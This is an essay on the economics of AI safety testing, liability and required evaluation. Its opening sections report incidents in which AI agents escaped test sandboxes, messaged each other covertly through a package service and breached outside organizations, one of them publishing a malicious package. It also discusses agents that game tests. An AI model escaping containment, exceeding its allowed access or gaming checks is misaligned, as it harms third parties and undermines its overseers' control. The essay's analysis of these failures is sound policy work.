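Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and to provide $100m of computing power for cyber defence. He did not ask for damages, according to TechSpot. The $100m was for future defence, so it is not an estimate of the damage. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported in late July that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

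### Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and all three happened in exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing firm.

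*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But mistakes in setting up the environment had left a connection open. The instructions may have made things worse, since a model has less reason to hold back if it treats every target as fake.

An engineer could probably have found this fault by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment before each test, which takes almost no effort. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed the same check because it blocked direct connections. To find OpenAI's fault, skilled testers would have had to attack the package service and discover flaws that its maker had missed. A simple check is therefore very likely to catch a setup mistake but has almost no chance of catching an unknown software flaw.

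Anthropic found the three incidents in six runs out of 141,006. An auditor who read the transcripts from 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to discover a breach that has already happened, and a developer needs automatic monitoring of every run.

In one of the incidents, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*. This resembles the hypothetical Risk C in the first section, except that the package came from a safety test.

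Two of the organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Victims who don't know about a breach can't complain or ask for compensation, so a developer that never looks for breaches may never have to pay for them. Such breaches may be common. By the end of July, METR had documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### What the companies bought afterwards

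Both companies then spent far more on checking and containment.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and sharply cut internet access for its research systems |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed its breaches; it paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated |
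| 5 August | OpenAI said that it was slowing its research to improve security |
| 26 August | OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work; its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI announced compulsory monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
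| By 1 September | Anthropic had temporarily halted training and reorganized |

The last entry comes from the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which doesn't give the length of the halt.

OpenAI also searched more than 7 billion log entries, using 3 million hours of processing on AI chips. Three experts valued that computing at between $4m and $15m, according to Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI*. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case it gave up research to run the search.

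These decisions are evidence of what the companies thought checking was worth in August. They don't prove that OpenAI should have spent as much on checking in June, before it knew that its agents could escape. They also don't show how much checking would have been best for society, since the companies were responding mainly to their own losses. By August, for example, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini notes that its handling of the breach could affect the price. OpenAI also cites the abilities of its next model, Astra, as a reason for the new safeguards, so the breach doesn't explain all of the spending.

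### A break-even calculation

The coverage rule shows how much a developer's decision can depend on who would bear the harm. The figures here are illustrative and are not estimates of the July breach. Suppose a check of the test environment costs $1m and finds half of the faults that would let agents escape, and that an escape would cause $50m of harm in total. The check is worth buying if the chance that such a fault exists is at least

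c / (d × H) = $1m / (0.5 × $50m) = 4%.

If the developer would bear only $5m of that harm, its own threshold is 40%. At any probability between 4% and 40%, the developer skips a check that would benefit society. The table also includes a developer that bears $20m, and a more expensive check that finds the same share of faults but delays the test.

| Cost of the check | Threshold for society ($50m) | Developer that bears $20m | Developer that bears $5m |
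|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| $5m | 20% | 50% | Never worth buying |

The $5m figure is probably too low for a breach this public, since OpenAI may have spent more than that on computing for the investigation alone. It may be too high for breaches that nobody notices, like two of those at Anthropic.

The developer might also find a cheaper safeguard than a full security review, such as the kind of monitoring OpenAI later used. At the 20% overhead mentioned earlier, $1m would pay for monitoring tests that use $5m of computing. Monitoring can alert staff while agents are still looking for a flaw, though it can't find the flaw in advance.

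### Whether OpenAI could have known

The omission may look obvious only in hindsight. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that even the maker of the package service did not know about. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the next company in this position may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which implies that OpenAI had a better excuse.

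One of OpenAI's own claims also benefits from hindsight. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation it improved its monitors' ability to recognize exactly this behaviour, so the version it had in early July might have missed it.

The tests measured hacking skill, which an agent also needs to escape its sandbox. A developer that expects a new model to be better at hacking should also expect it to be better at finding flaws in its sandbox, so a sandbox that contained the previous model may not contain the new one. Delangue told Forlini that he did not understand why any leading developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". He speaks for the victim, but his criticism is supported by the fact that OpenAI already had suitable monitors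 and had chosen to run them elsewhere.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach is a series of earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasized.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the alarm on 5 July still didn't understand that the agents were communicating |
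| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which had failed the night before | Engineers took it offline, blocked the known flaws, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |

Agents regained internet access early on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. They used a different flaw, so the repairs of 5 and 6 July may well have worked as intended, but it was a mistake to treat the known flaws as the only ones.

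The account of these warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR did not investigate the incidents during training or OpenAI's handling of the events, and it did not check the company's report. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but it may have left some out. It also judged the warnings differently in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post, that they "should have".

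Each reading fits a different period. In April, before anyone had seen agents misuse the package service in this way, a manager could reasonably have put the chance of an escape at 2%. On the illustrative figures, the $1m check would have been worth only $500,000 to society, so skipping it would have been efficient. By 5 July, agents had used one flaw in the service to reach the internet and another to take control of the service. A manager who knew this might have put the chance of a third serious flaw at 50%. The check would then have been worth $12.5m to society. It would have been worth $1.25m to a developer that bore only $5m of the harm, so even a selfish developer should have bought it before restarting the tests.

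Third-party harm could therefore explain why OpenAI did not pay for deeper checks of its sandbox in the spring, when harm was unlikely and would mostly fall on others, but it explains less of the July decision to restart the tests. By then, the company had already collected the evidence it needed, but the people who restarted the tests did not have all of it. Passing on the late-May report would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate such reports, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

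## Required testing and liability: economic models of harm to third parties

In the break-even calculation for the Hugging Face breach, the developer skipped a worthwhile check because it would bear only part of the harm. Making the developer liable for all the damage it causes would give it the same reason to check that society has, but a court can't collect more than the developer has.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

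The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can pay at most W loses at most W, however much harm it does, so it takes care as if the harm were W. For a developer that is liable for all harm, the coverage rule becomes

p × d × min(H, W) > c.

Suppose a developer has $10bn of assets, and its new model has a 1% chance of a fault that would do $100bn of harm. A test that finds the fault half the time avoids $500m of expected harm. The developer can lose only its assets, a tenth of the total harm, so the test is worth $50m to it. If the test costs $100m, the developer skips it, and society loses $400m in expectation.

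Higher damages don't help, because the developer already stands to lose everything. The developer also gains nothing from a safeguard that would cut the harm from $100bn to $20bn, since either amount would bankrupt it. The problem is worse for small companies. A start-up with $100m would take into account only a thousandth of the $100bn harm. For a valuable company, W includes the future profits that its owners would lose in a bankruptcy, so a large frontier developer may be judgment-proof only against a catastrophe.

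### Approval, testing and liability compared

Regulators can also act before harm happens, by requiring tests or approving each release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares these remedies in a model where nobody knows in advance how much harm a new AI system will do.

A single developer chooses how far its system departs from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on outsiders are less certain. The developer charges users exactly what the system is worth to them, so it collects the whole benefit. Any harm falls on every household, and the developer bears only one household's share.

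The model has two periods. In the first, the developer releases the system either to everyone or to a tiny test group. Either way, everyone then learns exactly how harmful the system is, and in the second period the developer sells it or withdraws it. Testing has no direct cost, but everyone outside the test group forgoes the system's benefit in the first period.

Suppose there are nine households and the system is worth 100. Counting the developer, ten parties suffer any harm, so release is good for society only if the harm to each is below 10. The developer considers only the harm to itself and releases the system whenever that is below 100. If the expected harm to each party is between 10 and 100, the developer immediately releases the system to everyone, although society would be better off with a test. After a test, it sells some systems that it should withdraw.

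| Policy | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| The regulator controls testing and release, but the developer isn't liable | The system is too novel |
| The regulator requires a test, but the developer isn't liable | The system is too novel, and the developer sells some harmful systems after the test |
| Unlimited liability | Best possible |
| Liability capped at the developer's revenue | The system is too novel and the developer tests too little, but it makes the right decision once it knows the harm |
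| Capped liability and a required test | Best possible if the system needs a test, needless delay if it doesn't |

Approval alone fails because it blocks only the worst systems. A developer whose system would be approved still collects the whole benefit and bears a tenth of the harm, so it takes too much risk when designing the system. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), the research finds that rules built on a single measure are unlikely to work. Unlimited liability is the exception, but only if the developer can always pay.

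A cap on liability affects a developer's decision more before a test than after it. Suppose a system would earn $2bn and has a 10% chance of doing $50bn of harm. The expected harm is $5bn, so the system should be tested before release. But the developer can't be charged more than its $2bn of revenue, so it expects to pay only $200m and releases the system without testing. If a test showed that the system was harmful, the developer would know that it would lose all its revenue and suffer some of the harm, and it would withdraw the system. A required test therefore gives a developer with capped liability the information it needs to decide correctly.

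### How the cost of testing changes the ranking

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that capped liability with required testing comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap. Requiring a test of every system means testing some that don't need it, but cheap tests waste little money.

The coverage rule can show what happens when testing is expensive. Suppose the developer with $10bn of assets has two systems. An update to an old model has a 0.1% chance of a fault that would do $100bn of harm, and a new design has a 1% chance of one equally harmful. A test always finds the fault, and repair is free. Testing the update is worth $100m to society and $10m to the developer, and testing the new design is worth $1bn to society and $100m to the developer. The table gives society's net gain compared with no testing.

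| Cost of each test | Capped liability alone | Capped liability, both tests required | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $1,090m | $1,090m | $1,090m |
| $50m | $950m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $200m | None | $700m | $800m |
| $600m | None | $100m loss | $400m |
| $1.2bn | None | $1.3bn loss | None |

If each test costs $5m, the developer tests both systems even without a rule. At $50m, it tests only the new design on its own, so a rule requiring both tests adds a worthwhile test of the update. At $200m, the developer tests neither without the rule, and requiring both brings a large gain even though it wastes $100m on the update. At $600m, requiring both tests is worse than requiring none, and the regulator should require only the test of the new design. At $1.2bn, it should require neither. The more a test costs, the more the regulator needs to know which systems are risky. The EU code's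 exemption for similar models is meant to help make that distinction.

In the 2023 model, the length of the first period determines both the cost of the test and the harm an untested system can do before the developer withdraws it. Under the paper's formulas, capped liability alone also comes close to the best outcome when that period is short. Required testing has a clear advantage only if an early release can quickly do lasting damage, as a malicious package can.

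### Developers who underestimate the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) rewrote the paper under the same title and changed their recommendation. In the new version, developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator can't observe what developers believe.

Unlimited liability also fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. If the regulator thinks the new design has a 1% chance of the $100bn fault and the developer thinks 0.1%, the developer values a perfect test at $100m instead of $1bn. This tenfold optimism has the same effect here as being able to pay only a tenth of the harm. A developer that sees no risk releases its system whatever the penalty.

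A tax on expected harm would lead to the right decision only if the regulator adjusted it to the developer's beliefs, and the developer could then lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct control in two stages. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release. If it is high, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, studies the results and then approves a wider release or orders a withdrawal. In the model, this gives the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

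The limit on users is a maximum because the test itself exposes outsiders to harm. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but each extra user adds less to that likelihood. Suppose a developer must quadruple the number of users to double the chance of learning something. If the developer values the information twice as highly as society does, relative to the harm from the test, it will choose a test group four times the size that is best for society.

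A test of this kind is a limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which restricted access to Claude Mythos so that the company could learn about its risks before a wider release. Their economic model therefore supports rules on staged release more directly than rules that require outside audits before any release.

The new version also assumes that a test leaves some uncertainty, which makes a cap on liability more damaging. Suppose that after a reassuring test, a system worth $500m still has a 1% chance of doing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn, twice the system's value, so society should not release it. But a developer with $10bn of assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay $100m and will release the system unless a regulator with the power to refuse stops it.

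Compulsory insurance might have some of the same effect, because an insurer that had to pay for the harm would charge careful developers less. But Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers want to exclude AI from corporate policies, so regulators can't assume that developers will find enough coverage.

The case for approval depends heavily on the regulator's judgement, because the model measures welfare by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the optimistic developer is right, the approval rule blocks useful systems. The model also leaves out fixed costs of testing. With such costs, some systems would be too risky to release untested but not promising enough to test, so nobody would use them.

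### Why owners can buy too much verification

In the models so far, a developer left alone always tests too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes an economy in which firms can also check too much. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents.

Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. The agent behaves as if it valued both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. The owner can't directly control the split, but can buy an amount of verification s at a cost of κs²/2. In a software company, verification might mean hidden tests that make it harder for bad code to earn credit. Each unit of s cuts the weight the agent gives its score by 63%, so the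 agent diverts less capacity.

Suppose first that an agent's diversion of capacity to an unauthorized task harms nobody outside the firm. An owner who verifies more expects the agent to do more useful work. The firm can hire more staff at the going wage to use that work, which keeps the work profitable and gives the agent a reason to continue. But when every firm does this, they compete for a fixed number of workers and wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, and the agents return some capacity to the unauthorized task. Each owner therefore gets a smaller improvement than they expected when they paid for verification, so a small cut in verification across all firms would raise welfare.

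The loss occurs because the agents' response makes verification less productive than each owner expected. The higher wages are not a loss, since workers receive them.

A shared risk can reverse this result. In Pinter's full model, an event that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. One firm's diversion barely changes that probability, so its owner ignores the effect, just as a developer ignores harm to outsiders. If all firms verify more, the event becomes less likely, and useful work becomes more attractive to the agents because the firm is more likely to keep the profit. Whether owners verify too much or too little depends on whether these gains outweigh the wage effect.

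In Pinter's numerical example, the event would destroy half of output and has a probability of about 4%. Agents divert 37% of their capacity, despite the verification that owners buy. Putting the paper's parameters into its formulas shows that the wage effect makes verification about 6% less effective at reducing diversion than owners expect. Each unit of verification lowers welfare by about 0.006 through this effect and raises it by about 0.024 by reducing the shared risk, on a scale where 0.01 is worth roughly 1% of current consumption. Owners in this example therefore verify too little. If diversion raised the shared risk only a quarter as much, the two effects would roughly cancel.

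Pinter gets a firmer result for moving money from AI capacity to verification, which raises welfare even when adding verification without cutting capacity would lower it. Owners who have chosen both freely get the same private return from the last dollar spent on each. In the example, firms can cut capacity by 0.0054 units and spend the savings on 0.01 more units of verification. Useful work stays the same at first, so the whole cut comes out of diverted capacity. Demand for workers doesn't change either, so there is no wage effect. The only remaining effect is a lower shared risk, and without a shared risk the gain is zero.

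The result covers only small shifts from a point where owners have made the best private choice and agents divert some capacity. It also requires that the feedback between diversion and risk is not too strong. Pinter doesn't show that a subsidy for verification would produce the right shift, because firms might respond by changing their capacity in other ways. The model assumes a formula for how verification lowers the agent's reward for diversion, and nobody has measured how well real checks do this.

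To get rough magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models to suggest parameter values. Their central answers implied that there is little diversion and that the shared risk adds little to it. These answers are guesses by the kind of system under study, so they are weak evidence about the size of the problem.

### Who underinvests along the supply chain

Many companies pay a developer for access to an AI model instead of training their own. If the model causes an accident, the customer may be blamed for a fault that the developer could have fixed more cheaply. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how one developer and several competing customers divide the work of making a model safe.

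Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model for their chatbots. The provider can pay for safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for further training that helps only itself. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money and damage their reputations. The provider loses nothing directly, but an agency will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

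The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and the industry gains nothing from that shift in customers. With five agencies and moderately similar services (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency that lowers its own costs raises its profit 2.3 times as much as the industry's. If customers' gains also count, those five agencies invest slightly too little, but nine would invest too much.

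The provider may underinvest because it has to share the gains. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency, so it keeps half of the gain from a safer model. With a typical setting for how well its training carries over to the agencies' work (ρ = 0.5), it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The shortfall is usually larger if it charges by the amount of text processed, because such fees also discourage use.

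If a $1m test would save each of 100 customers $50,000, no customer will buy it alone, although together they would save $5m. This is an argument for requiring the developer to do the testing. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for the provider's model never lowers total investment in safety. But if the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

The model covers frequent, minor failures and excludes catastrophes. It also assumes perfect enforcement, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. It shows that a provider can underinvest even when only its customers' money is at stake. Harm to people outside the supply chain would usually increase this underinvestment.

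### When harm to outsiders justifies more testing

These models suggest a test for any proposed requirement. Let L be what the developer would lose if a fault did harm, including damages, customers and reputation. Let D be what a delay costs everyone except the developer. The developer skips the check if it costs more than p × d × L, and society gains from the check if it is worth more than c + D. A requirement therefore helps when

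p × d × L < c < p × d × H − D.

Here d should count only faults whose discovery would lead someone to repair or withdraw the system, and H should count only the harm that would remain after cheaper remedies. The table starts with the $100bn fault from the beginning of this section and changes one condition at a time. The test costs the developer $100m.

| Case | Worth to the developer | Worth to society | Cost of delay to others | Should a regulator require the test? |
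|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay $10bn | $50m | $500m | $50m | Yes |
| It can pay the full $100bn, and courts will make it | $500m | $500m | $50m | No, the developer will buy it |
| Nobody would act on the result | None | None | $50m | No |
| A staged release already prevents 80% of the harm | $50m | $100m | $50m | No |
| Delay withholds large benefits from others | $50m | $500m | $500m | No |

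When much of the harm goes uncompensated, L is much smaller than H. If the developer bears 90% of the harm, a testing requirement can help only when the test costs between 90% and 100% of its value to society. If the developer bears 10%, the range widens to between 10% and 100%. The right remedy depends on why the developer doesn't pay. If it has the money but victims struggle to prove their case, a legislature could change the rules of evidence or liability, and the developer could then decide which tests were worthwhile. That won't work for victims who never notice the harm, like two of the organizations that Anthropic's models breached.

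Liability also fails when losses exceed what the developer can pay. Somebody then has to require a test, insurance or approval in advance. This is the strongest case for compulsory testing, but it applies mainly to rare, very large harms, and tests are least likely to reveal the faults that cause them.

For a test to be worth requiring, its result must also be able to change a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. But even an inconclusive test can change a decision. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the developer would ignore the result, a regulator must be able to act on it.

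A cheaper remedy can make the test unnecessary. In the table, a staged release prevents most of the harm because the developer notices the problem while the system has few users. Staged release works for faults that show up early and do damage in proportion to use, but not if a single user can cause a disaster or the developer can't withdraw the model.

### Benefits that a required test delays

The most serious objection to compulsory testing is that AI can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. A model that finds security flaws protects people who have never used it, and a safer self-driving car protects pedestrians. The developer can't charge these people, so it may ignore their gains just as it ignores their losses. If the gains are larger than the losses, the developer may wait too long to release its system even when no testing is required. In RAND's simulations of self-driving cars,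 a long delay led to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths.

In both versions of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer collects the whole benefit and outsiders can only lose. This assumption favours testing. They cite contrasting work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which faster adoption can be better for society if people learn about AI's harms by using it and can stop using it when they find them.

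The delay from required testing can do harm even when companies compete, because the rule holds back every company at once. When only one company pauses to test, its customers may have a rival to turn to.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Regulators may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

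A regulator can reduce D and still require the test. It can let developers test while they are still finishing the product, let them release it to a limited group during the test, or set a deadline after which the release goes ahead unless the regulator objects. In the last row of the table, the test is worth $500m to society but costs $600m, of which $500m comes from the delay. If the developer ran half of the test before the system was ready for release, the delay would cost $250m and the total would fall to $350m, so the test would be worth requiring.
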